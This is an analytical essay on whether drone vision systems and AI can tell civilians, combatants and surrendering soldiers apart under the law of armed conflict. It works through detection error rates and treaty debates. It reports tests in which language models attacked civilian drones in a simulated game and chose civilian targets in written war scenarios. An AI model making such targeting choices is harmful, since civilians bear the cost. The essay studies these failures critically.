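The longest record of strikes outside Ukraine concerns the Pentagon's Maven, which is not an onboard system. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American strikes in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises a version of the study in the Intercept, Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum civilian death toll rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

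The study cannot isolate the software's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. The earlier period had only 64 strikes, so the increase from one in seven to one in five could also be due to chance. The figures are evidence against a confident claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't include an error rate for its vision models.

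Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's role is better known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men were killed and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. The software's detection of the vehicle was correct and would have counted as a success in a recognition test.

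## Whether a camera can tell civilians, combatants and people who surrender apart

Maven's software found the vehicle during the Baghdadi raid, but people later disputed whether the men attacked in it were fighters or farm labourers. Under the law of armed conflict, that difference determines whether an attack on a person is lawful. A detector assigns classes such as "person" or "soldier" from appearance, but legal status depends largely on people's roles, intentions and recent actions.

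### The legal categories

The main rules for wars between states are in the first *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. The table lists the categories and the signs of each that a camera might record.

| Category | Legal test | Lawful target? | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Member of the armed forces, except medical and religious personnel | Yes | Uniform, weapon |
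| Civilian | Anyone who is not a member of the armed forces (Article 50) | No | Ordinary clothes |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Commits hostile acts (Article 51(3)) | Only while doing so | Firing, planting a bomb |
| Medical personnel | Assigned only to medical work | No, unless they commit hostile acts | Red cross, stretcher |
| Person hors de combat | In enemy hands, clearly surrendering, or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness, and neither hostile nor trying to escape (Article 41) | No | Raised hands, white flag, stillness |

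Visible signs are weak evidence of a person's legal status. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons but notes that a civilian who calls in mortar fire by mobile phone can count as taking a direct part in hostilities. From the air, that person looks like anyone else making a call. In some conflicts civilians carry guns out of necessity, so carrying a rifle does not prove that someone is a fighter. Medics are protected because they are assigned to medical duties, and the red cross is only a sign of that assignment.

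Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so the protection does not depend only on what the attacker believed. According to a legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, it covers the time between surrender and capture. The rule can therefore cover a soldier who surrenders to a drone when no enemy troops are nearby.

### A person lying beside a rifle

Suppose a drone's camera shows a person in military clothing lying still among trees beside a rifle. The person may be a soldier who is aiming or hiding, and so a lawful target. A soldier too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack. If the soldier is dead, an attack achieves nothing and may kill a medic who has come to check. A soldier who is aiming, hiding, wounded or dead can look nearly the same in a single frame.

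Watching a person for longer can help show whether they are aiming, hiding, wounded or dead. A barrel that follows the drone suggests aiming, and any movement rules out death. But a soldier in hiding keeps still on purpose, and a wounded soldier who is crawling may look like one taking up a position. If the camera recorded the person firing a minute ago, that is evidence they were fighting then, but they may have been hit since.

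Correctly recognising a wound would not be enough to establish that a person is protected from attack. In its legal casebook, the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) defines the wounded and sick as people who need medical assistance, but the legal definition excludes those who keep fighting. Wood stresses that the test is whether the wound has made the person incapable of self-defence.

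Sparrow, a philosopher, suggests in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Sparrow does not claim that this would be enough for a lawful attack, and a person beside a rifle may be unable to fight. In a hypothetical group of 100 people found in that position, 50 might be aiming or hiding, 20 incapacitated and 30 dead. Software that found every person and every rifle would have a perfect recognition score, but the 20 incapacitated people it reported would be legally protected from attack.

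Wood replies that attackers are judged legally on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the enemy directly. The pilot of a fast aircraft can do neither, so the legal standard is lower for the pilot. A small drone falls between the two. It can hover a few metres away and watch, so its operators have less excuse than the pilot for not knowing.

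### Weapons and uniforms from the air

Most training data for finding people from the air does not distinguish between civilians, combatants and people who surrender. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that most aerial datasets that label only people are for search and rescue, where finding any person counts as a success.

Current software can fail even at the simpler task of detecting a person. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) cites a test on colour images from a police search over forest, taken from about 300 m with each pixel covering 4 cm. A person lying in the open would be about 40 pixels long. Fewer than 3.5% of the detections were correct when software looked for anything unusual, and a trained YOLOv12 model also failed.

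The signs that someone is a civilian, a combatant or surrendering are smaller than the person. The table gives their size in pixels when the 640-pixel camera with a 40-degree view captures them side-on.

| Sign | Assumed size | At 50 m | At 100 m | At 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a rifle | 90 cm | 16 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Width of a white cloth | 50 cm | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Width of an armband or forearm | 10 cm | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

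In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a baseline detector had an average precision of 41.0% overall and 15.3% on small objects. It performed poorly on partly hidden guns, guns in the background and objects similar in size and shape to guns. A rifle 8 pixels long would be hard to detect even compared with other small objects.

Developers have sometimes treated a gun as proof that someone is a combatant. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a remotely operated robot that labelled anyone with a gun a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one a civilian. The screen showed a percentage as the probability that the person was a terrorist, although the network had learned only to detect guns. It would have classed a friendly soldier carrying a gun as a probable terrorist, and an enemy soldier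 who had put down a rifle as a civilian.

People also draw false conclusions from objects. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car. Even if a model had correctly labelled the jugs as containers, the label would not have shown what was in them.

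Uniforms seem more promising, because soldiers in regular armies wear them to be distinguishable. Wood writes that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, but cites a 2016 policy report and a 2020 law article rather than a recognition test. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS disagrees. She told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or even a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". Her view deserves more weight for small drones because it concerns the cameras and data that Ukraine uses.

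A dataset with a "soldier" label does not settle Bondar's point. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) compares how a compact YOLO model performs on thermal, greyscale and night-vision versions of KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with a "soldier" class. A model can score well on that class by labelling every person a soldier, unless the test images also contain many civilians in similar places.

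### Raised hands, white flags and red crosses

*Pose2Drone* (2021) shows how a drone can read gestures. A network locates the body's joints, and simple geometry then classifies the position of the arms. If both arms are raised for a set number of consecutive frames, the drone receives the command "Up". The method needs both arms in view, and the user is facing a drone they want to control. A soldier who can raise only one arm because of an injury could not make the gesture. From directly overhead, raised arms point at the camera and nearly disappear into the outline of the head and shoulders.

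A white flag is easier to see, but its meaning depends on the scene. *MUCAR* (2025) tests vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, on phrases with two meanings. One is an Indonesian phrase that can mean surrendering or just lifting a white flag. Given a picture of a paintball game, Qwen2.5-VL correctly chose surrender. Given a picture of a person holding up a white flag in an open field, another model also chose surrender, although the benchmark's answer was the literal one. On a battlefield that mistake would spare someone, but it suggests that the model responded more to the symbol's usual meaning than to the scene.

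Emblems have a fixed meaning, but a camera can recognise one only if it covers enough pixels in the image. A red cross one metre wide on a vehicle's roof would be about nine pixels wide at 100 m and three at 300 m, too few to show its shape reliably. The shape of many vehicles that carry the wounded may not identify them as medical either, since Wood notes that both armies in Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for medical evacuation as well as for assaults.

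Stephen Bornstein, founder of Athena AI, told the Australian engineering magazine Create Digital that the company's system learns to label a person, a child, a gun and a Red Cross sign. The labels are meant to make a human operator pause and look again. Before relying on a label, an army would need to know its recall (the share of real instances the system detects), because an operator who expects a warning may look less carefully when none appears.

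### What vision-language models have been tested on

A developer could ask a vision-language model directly whether a person is surrendering. Researchers have so far tested parts of that judgement separately.

*TDBench* (2025) used a driving simulator to show models the same bicycles, cars and trucks from heights of 5 to 150 m. The models' accuracy generally fell as the camera rose.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash could avoid harmless targets in a simulated game. The models had to pick out hostile drones from pictures that also showed birds and civilian drones. In 240 games they attacked at most one bird, but each model attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more. Birds have a different outline from drones, while the civilian drones differed from the hostile ones mainly in colour, markings and build.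 Civilians and soldiers also share an outline, so models could plausibly confuse them in a similar way. These were small, fast models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) includes three hostile drones in its test. One is an ordinary commercial quadcopter carrying a grenade, so a model that treats every consumer drone as civilian would misclassify it. The test uses nine images, which is too few to establish an error rate.

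*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested the judgement of language models by giving them written descriptions of simulated conflicts. Every model chose some civilian targets. The models did not have to recognise anything in a picture, so better cameras would not have prevented those choices.

No published experiment appears to test whether a model can make the full judgement of whom the law protects, using drone video of people whose true status the testers know. Testers could film soldiers, medics and civilians acting out set situations from realistic distances, though acted wounds might look different from real ones. Real footage is hard to label because annotators often cannot tell a person's true status from it. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, proposed training a model on combat videos from the internet. Their caption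 for five sample images describes the people as "wounded or dead", although the model would have to treat the wounded and the dead differently.

### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have surrendered to drones while people watched the video and decided what it meant. 24 Канал reported in July 2026 that Ukraine's 425th assault regiment had used a drone with a loudspeaker near Pokrovsk to order three Russians to lay down their arms. The operation took two days, and the men followed the drone to Ukrainian positions.

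Russian state media describe similar exchanges. Andrei Morozov, a drone platoon commander, said in Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) that after some Ukrainian soldiers laid down their weapons, his unit dropped them a radio tuned to its frequency. He said the soldiers used it to contact Russian troops, who escorted them in. RIA Novosti (2026) reported that a drone had led another Ukrainian soldier to Russian lines.

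In these accounts, the operators gave an instruction or opened a conversation, then watched whether the person complied. Leaving a weapon behind and following a drone across open ground is much better evidence of surrender than raised arms in a single frame. Software could perhaps do part of this by playing a recorded order and tracking the response, but the drone would have to wait for that response, which an FPV drone in its final dive cannot do.

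Both armies publicise successful surrenders to encourage more of them, so the accounts cannot show how often operators miss an attempt. The number of people surrendering may be large. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's claim that one operation, which used robots dropped behind enemy lines, led to the capture of more than 250 troops. An autonomous drone sent into such an operation would probably encounter people who were surrendering.

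### Sparrow's argument about surrender

Sparrow argues that recognising surrender is harder than recognising soldiers because the software must understand what people are doing and why. The signals of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit. In Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to make this so plain to the enemy that missing it would be negligent.

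A drone would also have to deal with perfidy, which includes faking surrender to gain an advantage. If it spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it appeared and resume fighting when it left. But if it gave the gesture less weight, it might attack people who were really surrendering.

Wood replies that the law requires soldiers who want protection to express their intention to surrender clearly, so an attacker does not have to guess it. The accepted signals, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, also make it harder for them to fight. He says that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some autonomous systems already do. His evidence is that South Korean point-defence systems "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. Even if the claim is true, a fixed system that can challenge a person and wait has an easier task than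 a moving drone.

Wood is persuasive on the legal test, but his reply doesn't settle whether a signal that is clear to a person nearby is also clear in a drone's video. Perfidy is a smaller obstacle than Sparrow suggests if an army is willing to let some enemies escape, because its drones could break off their attack on anyone who appears to surrender, even falsely. The army would have to abandon some attacks and might lose some drones, which would give it a reason to make the software less cautious.

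People also disagree about how reliable a drone must be. Sparrow describes three possible standards: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Someone who wants only to reduce deaths could accept the first, but someone who thinks a surrendered soldier has a right to be spared would ask for at least the second. Without measured error rates for people or machines, nobody can say whether a given drone meets any of these standards.

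### Whether a machine could ever make the judgement

Some critics hold that machines cannot judge a person's status at all. Wood quotes Guarini and Bello, who argue that telling combatants from others often requires attributing mental states to them, and Noel Sharkey, who says that no robot has the properties needed to do so. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) criticises automated targeting itself because it works only by turning people into objects and categories.

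Sparrow reasons that if people can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in theory do so too. Wood acknowledges that Guarini and Bello also allowed for future progress. People also have to infer intentions from behaviour and context. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, therefore compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers rather than with an ideal observer.

The claim that machines could never distinguish civilians, combatants and people who surrender is therefore hard to defend, but an army would still have to show that a particular drone can. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess military AI, and that the opacity of these systems limits testing further. This objection is about testing rather than any permanent limit on what software can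 recognise, so better models would answer it only if testers could also measure how those models behave around real people.

### Place, time and behaviour

Others argue that a drone does not need to determine each person's status if its commander restricts where, when and against what it may act. Wood says that attacking equipment in a war between regular armies is largely a matter of recognising objects. Where fighters wear no uniform, the software could hold fire until someone points a weapon or shoots. In a combat zone that civilians have left, the people who remain are mostly soldiers.

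Such limits reduce some errors much more than others. An evacuation removes most civilians but does not protect people who are wounded or surrendering, who are most common where the fighting is. Having the drone wait for a hostile act before attacking protects them better, since someone who is firing has not surrendered. Sparrow points out that soldiers would quickly learn to stop firing when a drone was near, which is lawful. The rule would also prevent the drone from attacking troops on the move or in prepared positions, so commanders would be tempted to relax it.

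The time between launch and strike matters because a person's status can change in that time. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo fired at a ship under observation. If the crew surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime. A weapon on a "long leash" searches for its own targets, perhaps for hours, and no human has checked whether the people it finds have surrendered. An FPV drone that reaches its marked target in 25 seconds is close to the tight leash, while a drone that patrols a road overnight is clearly on the long one.

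Software may recognise surrender most easily when it involves vehicles. According to Sparrow, tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and placing themselves on or beside the tank. These changes are larger than a raised arm, so they are easier to see from a distance. But a detector trained only to find tanks would not distinguish a surrendering crew's tank from any other, so developers would have to collect examples and train it to do so.

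### Signals that machines can read

If cameras cannot reliably recognise people's status, people could wear markers that signal it. Defense Advancement's *New AI, Computer-Vision Capabilities for Teal 2 Military-Grade Drone* describes drone software that already recognises infrared beacons and other markers worn by friendly forces. Someone without a beacon is not necessarily an enemy, since civilians do not wear them and soldiers can lose theirs.

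In a 2023 paper, Hinck and colleagues, most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, designed a system to identify hospitals and other protected sites to approaching weapons. The building sends out a radar signal. The weapon calculates where the signal comes from and checks a database for a protected site there. It then sends a radio query to a tag on the building, and if the tag answers correctly, the weapon breaks off its attack. Jamming could block the database check. The design then falls back on a human operator, but a drone without a link cannot reach one. The 2023 paper reports no tests. A journal version, *A next generation protective emblem*, followed in 2024.

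Because people on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting radio tags in all portable weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. That would help a farmer with a shovel, but not a wounded soldier lying beside a rifle, because the rifle's tag would still transmit. They also suggest that software might tell injured soldiers from active ones by how their tags move, but this would not separate the wounded from those in hiding. Every manufacturer would have to take part, old weapons would need new tags, and any soldier who removed a tag would appear to be protected.

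Sparrow considers a beacon that soldiers would switch on to surrender. It could work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but few armies could give one to every soldier, and militias would have none. A soldier whose beacon was broken could not surrender to a drone that held fire only for beacons. If drones also had to hold fire for raised hands and white flags, they would still need to recognise those signals.

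False signals could undermine all these schemes. Hinck and colleagues propose digital certificates that a neutral body such as the ICRC could issue and revoke. But a drone that turns away from a false emblem may never be able to report it, so its owners could not gather evidence of the abuse and might stop trusting the signal. The radio that Morozov's unit dropped is a far simpler machine-readable signal. It is also harder to fake for long, because a person at the other end can ask questions.

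## What measured error rates imply for lawful autonomous attack

If a camera cannot establish whether a person is protected, an army might use its drones only against military vehicles. The detector will still report some civilian vehicles as targets. The share of its reports that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles in the searched area that are military.

### Why most reports can be wrong

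Let r be the detector's recall, f its false-positive rate and p the base rate. The detector correctly reports a share rp of the vehicles in the area as targets and wrongly reports a share f(1 − p), so its precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The table assumes a recall of 90% and 1,000 vehicles.

| Vehicles in the area | False-positive rate | Real targets reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Precision |
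|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 2% | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| 900 military, 100 civilian | 2% | 810 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 0.1% | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 military, 998 civilian | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |

The first two rows describe the same detector, but more than half of its reports are wrong on a busy road behind the front, compared with about one in 400 in an area full of military vehicles. Cutting the false-positive rate to a twentieth raises precision on the busy road to 95%, but precision falls again if targets become rarer.

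Each report multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by r/f, which is 45 for the detector in the first row, so odds of 1 to 49 become 45 to 49. Better recall hardly helps, since even if the detector found all 20 military vehicles, only 51% of its reports would be correct. For 99% of reports to be correct on this road, the detector could wrongly report no more than one civilian vehicle in about 5,400.

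Published tests rarely give a false-positive rate for civilian vehicles, so 2% is an assumption. The true rate may be higher for types of vehicle missing from the training data. In the tests by Montoya and colleagues, YOLOv8 reported 23% to 44% of unfamiliar objects as a known class that they resembled. If a military model made this error at the same rate across all 980 civilian vehicles, it would report 225 to 431 of them as targets, alongside the 18 real ones. That is a pessimistic case, because many cars look little like military vehicles and a developer can train the model on civilian trucks.

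The base rate also affects what a confidence score means. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten on test images in which half the vehicles are military. On a road where 2% are military, boxes with the same score would be correct only about 16% of the time, even if the vehicles looked the same as in the test. Calibrating a model on strike footage full of targets therefore does not calibrate it for searching ordinary traffic.

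A drone may also search an area that contains no targets. If it passes 200 civilian vehicles with a false-positive rate of 2%, it has a 98% chance of reporting at least one as a target. At 0.1% the chance is still 18%. If the drone attacks the first thing it reports, any such false report will lead it to hit a civilian vehicle, however good its recall is.

### Repeated looks

A drone usually sees a vehicle in many frames, and the developer decides how to combine the results. The next table uses the same 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles. In the third column, all errors are independent. In the last column, half of the false alarms come from the 1% of civilian vehicles that the detector mistakes for military ones in every frame.

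| Rule for reporting a target | Real targets reported | Civilian vehicles reported, independent errors | Civilian vehicles reported, half the errors persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 18 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Detection in any of 30 looks | 20 | 445 | 265 |
| Detection in all of three looks | 14.6 | 0.01 | 9.8 |

Requiring three looks to agree eliminates almost all false alarms and raises precision above 99.9% if the errors are independent, but precision reaches only 60% if the errors persist from look to look. The persistent case is closer to what happens in drone flight, because an object that looks like a target in one frame usually still does in the next. A look from another direction or with a thermal camera is more likely to reveal the mistake than another frame from the same approach.

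### One model on many drones

Errors can also repeat from drone to drone. Suppose 50 drones with the same model each pass a bus of the same type every day, and the model mistakes this type for a launcher 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the drones misidentify one bus a day on average, and the chance that they misidentify ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. If the model instead fails only in low winter sun, which occurs one day in 50, the average is the same, but the drones misidentify no buses on 49 days and all 50 on the remaining one.

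The second pattern is more dangerous because a commander who launches all the drones together cannot learn from the first mistake in time to stop the others. A second drone running the same model is also a poor check on the first. However, common software lets an army correct a known fault on every drone at once, whereas pilots have to be retrained individually.

### What a test without errors can prove

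A detector that makes no errors in n independent trials could still have an error rate of roughly 3/n, by the same calculation as for the demonstration strikes. If testers show a detector 300 different civilian vehicles and it reports none of them, its false-positive rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a third of its reports on the busy road with 20 military vehicles could be wrong.

It takes about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%, and about 16,000 to show that it is low enough for 99% precision on the busy road. The trials must also be varied, since 300 cars filmed on one afternoon would not reveal a fault that appears only in low sun.

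The result also applies only to the tested conditions. Three kinds of weather, three landscapes, and day and night make 18 combinations, so 3,000 trials of each would total 54,000. Testers could pool the results if error rates were the same in all combinations, but error rates differed widely in the experiments in darkness, rain and snow.

Recorded video makes tests of this size easier. A developer can run a new model on thousands of stored clips of civilian traffic overnight and repeat the test after each retraining. But stored clips don't include the enemy's latest decoys or the effects of a new camera, so they are more useful for identifying a bad model than for proving that a good one is safe.

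### The attacker's legal duties

The law of armed conflict places its duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Many states interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

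When a drone selects its own target, the people responsible must do their verification before launch, without knowing which object the drone will attack. They can estimate the base rate, find out how the detector performs in similar conditions and limit where the drone searches. A commander who sends the 2% detector over the busy road could know from these figures that any given attack is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one, so it is hard to see how that commander has verified anything.

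A working radio link allows more verification. Suppose an operator reviews every report and approves 90% of the real targets and 10% of the false ones. The 10% comes from Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, whose trained observers made errors at that rate with clear, close images. On the busy road, 16 real targets and two civilian vehicles would pass the review, raising precision from 48% to 89%. The improvement would be smaller if the operator and the software made the same mistakes, and it would disappear if the operator approved everything.

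Article 50 of the protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and Article 52 makes a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Britain declared on ratification that these rules apply only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information. A developer can build a rule for doubt into the software by setting a high confidence threshold, but a score of 0.9 means a 10% chance of error only if the model is calibrated for the place where the drone flies.

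Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. A detector with a precision of 48% in mixed traffic comes close to this description when used there, but not when used against a military column. Its error rate is therefore better evidence of whether a particular use is lawful than of whether the drone itself is.

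Those responsible must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. No person can do that for a drone without a radio link. The software could break off the attack when a closer view lowers its confidence. This would catch errors caused by distance or blur, but it would not spare a civilian truck that the software still classifies as military at close range. Lawyers also disagree about whether something can "become apparent" when no human is watching. If it cannot, an army could cut its own link to escape a duty meant to protect civilians.

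Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review every new weapon and determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous drone need separate error rates for each condition in which the army intends to use it, because an overall average would hide poor performance in snow or at dusk. They also have to decide when retraining has changed the drone enough to need another review, and the protocol gives no guidance on this.

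### Why there is no legal error rate

No treaty sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, for an attack to be lawful. The rules use words such as "feasible", "doubt" and "excessive", which people apply to the facts of each case.

Judges have used a numerical error threshold once, in a case about artillery. In 2011 the trial chamber in the Gotovina case, at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a legitimate target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeals chamber rejected this standard the following year because the trial judges had not explained how they derived it from the evidence. The appeal decision doesn't exclude numerical evidence, but it suggests that judges would want to know how a detector performed in the actual conditions of an attack before giving weight to its error rate.

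National policies do not set a numerical error limit either. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal site, compares several of them. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Drones with 60% and 99% precision could each meet or fail such a standard, depending on who supervises them and how.

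The same 2% false-positive rate produces a precision of 48% in one place and 99.8% in another, which is a good argument against a fixed legal limit on that rate. A limit on the expected share of wrong attacks in each mission would avoid this problem, but commanders would then need a reliable estimate of how many civilian vehicles are in the area, which is often what they know least about.

### Misidentification and harm from a correct attack

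Suppose a drone correctly identifies an ammunition truck parked near a farmhouse, and the explosion is likely to injure the people inside. In law, this is incidental harm. Article 51 prohibits the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a commander may sometimes lawfully attack knowing that civilians will probably be hurt.

If the drone instead mistakes the farmer's own truck for an ammunition truck, there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm. Whether the attack was lawful then depends on whether the people responsible did enough to verify the target and reasonably believed it was an ammunition truck. An army cannot simply set an acceptable number of incidental deaths and count deaths from misidentification towards it.

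If a drone mistakenly hits five civilian trucks in 100 attacks and kills each driver, five civilians die. The expected number of civilian deaths is the same for 100 attacks on correct targets that each have a 5% chance of killing one bystander, but the legal analysis is different. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, however, uses the term "unintended engagement" for both force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target and unacceptable collateral damage.

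Measured error rates make the law on mistakes harder to apply. A soldier who misjudges one vehicle in bad light may have made a reasonable mistake. A commander who knows that 5% of a drone's reports are wrong can expect about 50 mistaken attacks in every 1,000, without knowing which ones they will be. One could argue that each attack still rests on a reasonable belief, because the target is 95% likely to be military. The opposing argument is that the commander has chosen a method known to kill civilians and has to show that no feasible check would have reduced the number of deaths. The second argument is stronger wherever such a check exists, for instance review by an operator with a working link to the drone.

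A false positive does not always lead to a legal violation. An attack on an inflatable tank wastes a drone but may harm nobody. For a legal review, testers should therefore count false positives on civilians, protected people and civilian objects separately from those on decoys and wrecks.

### Limits on area, time and target type

Commanders can change the base rate by restricting the search. In the table below, 10 of the 20 military vehicles are tanks, and recall is 90% throughout. The false-positive rate is 2% for military vehicles in general and an assumed 0.1% for tanks, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

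| Restriction | Real targets reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 military, 980 civilian) | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| Half the search time | 9 | 9.8 | 48% |
| Smaller area (20 military, 30 civilian) | 18 | 0.6 | 97% |
| Tanks only | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Smaller area and tanks only | 9 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| Smaller area, but the column has left and 200 civilian vehicles have arrived | 0 | 4 | 0% |

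A time limit alone halves the number of wrong attacks but leaves their share unchanged. It is mainly useful for preventing the case in the last row, because the information used to choose the area is less likely to be out of date after ten minutes than after ten hours. Area and time limits therefore work best together.

The smaller area helps only if the commander's information about it is right. Refugees and ambulances may use the same road as a retreating column. The restriction to tanks is more reliable because it depends on what the vehicles look like rather than where they are. But it makes the drone ignore the ten other military vehicles, and an army that attacks mostly supply trucks would gain little from it. It also doesn't protect the crew of a friendly or surrendering tank.

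None of these limits works as well for people. If a detector recognises human beings but cannot tell whether they are wounded or surrendering, it reports protected people at the same rate as combatants. Then r equals f, and a report does not change the odds that the person is a lawful target. If one person in ten along a trench is hors de combat, about one attack in ten will be on someone the law protects, however accurately the detector finds people.

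### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, adds that rules on human control would apply to all other autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, the ICRC suggested limiting the targets of those other weapons to objects that are military by nature, restricting the area, duration and scale of their use, and keeping them away from places where civilians are present.

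The arithmetic supports much of this. Limits on area and target type produce the largest gains in precision, and no published error rate exists for telling a combatant from a surrendering person. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* also warns that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike. This fits a drone searching a road quite well, because its commander can predict roughly how many of its attacks will be wrong but not which ones.

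Negotiators would have to define "unpredictable" in the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the definition determines how much the ban covers. If a weapon is unpredictable whenever its user cannot foresee each individual target, the ban would cover almost all autonomous target selection. If a well-measured error rate makes a weapon predictable enough, the ban would cover mainly drones that nobody has tested properly or that keep learning in flight.

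Opponents of the ban on targeting people can point to a defended trench line that all civilians have left. A drone there might make fewer mistakes than artillery, which cannot recognise anything, yet the ban would forbid only the drone. Opponents can also object that the ban would apply even to a future system that testers had shown to be better than soldiers.

Part of the reply is that artillery crews attack a position someone has chosen, whereas the drone selects which individuals to pursue, including wounded people crawling away. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in a joint statement quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. That objection would apply even to a drone that never made a mistake, so reducing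 errors could not resolve it. People who oppose autonomous killing only because of its errors would have to reconsider if the errors became rare enough.

### The American approach of testing and judgement

The United States relies on testing, senior approval and the judgement of commanders instead of a ban. Under the Department of Defense's directive, testers must evaluate an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

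The directive addresses several of the problems the experiments exposed. It lists decoys among the causes of failure and requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for new tests. A substantial change in the algorithms, the intended targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new senior review. However, human-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles and attack only equipment are exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

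The directive does not state an acceptable error rate. It makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't give any. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The acceptable level arguably has to vary, since a drone over a naval battle and a drone over a suburb pose very different risks, but outsiders cannot check a standard that officials set case by case and do not publish.

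Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly criticises the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because neither the 2023 version nor the one before it explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 version also replaced "shall" with "will", which the group considers weaker, although a Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

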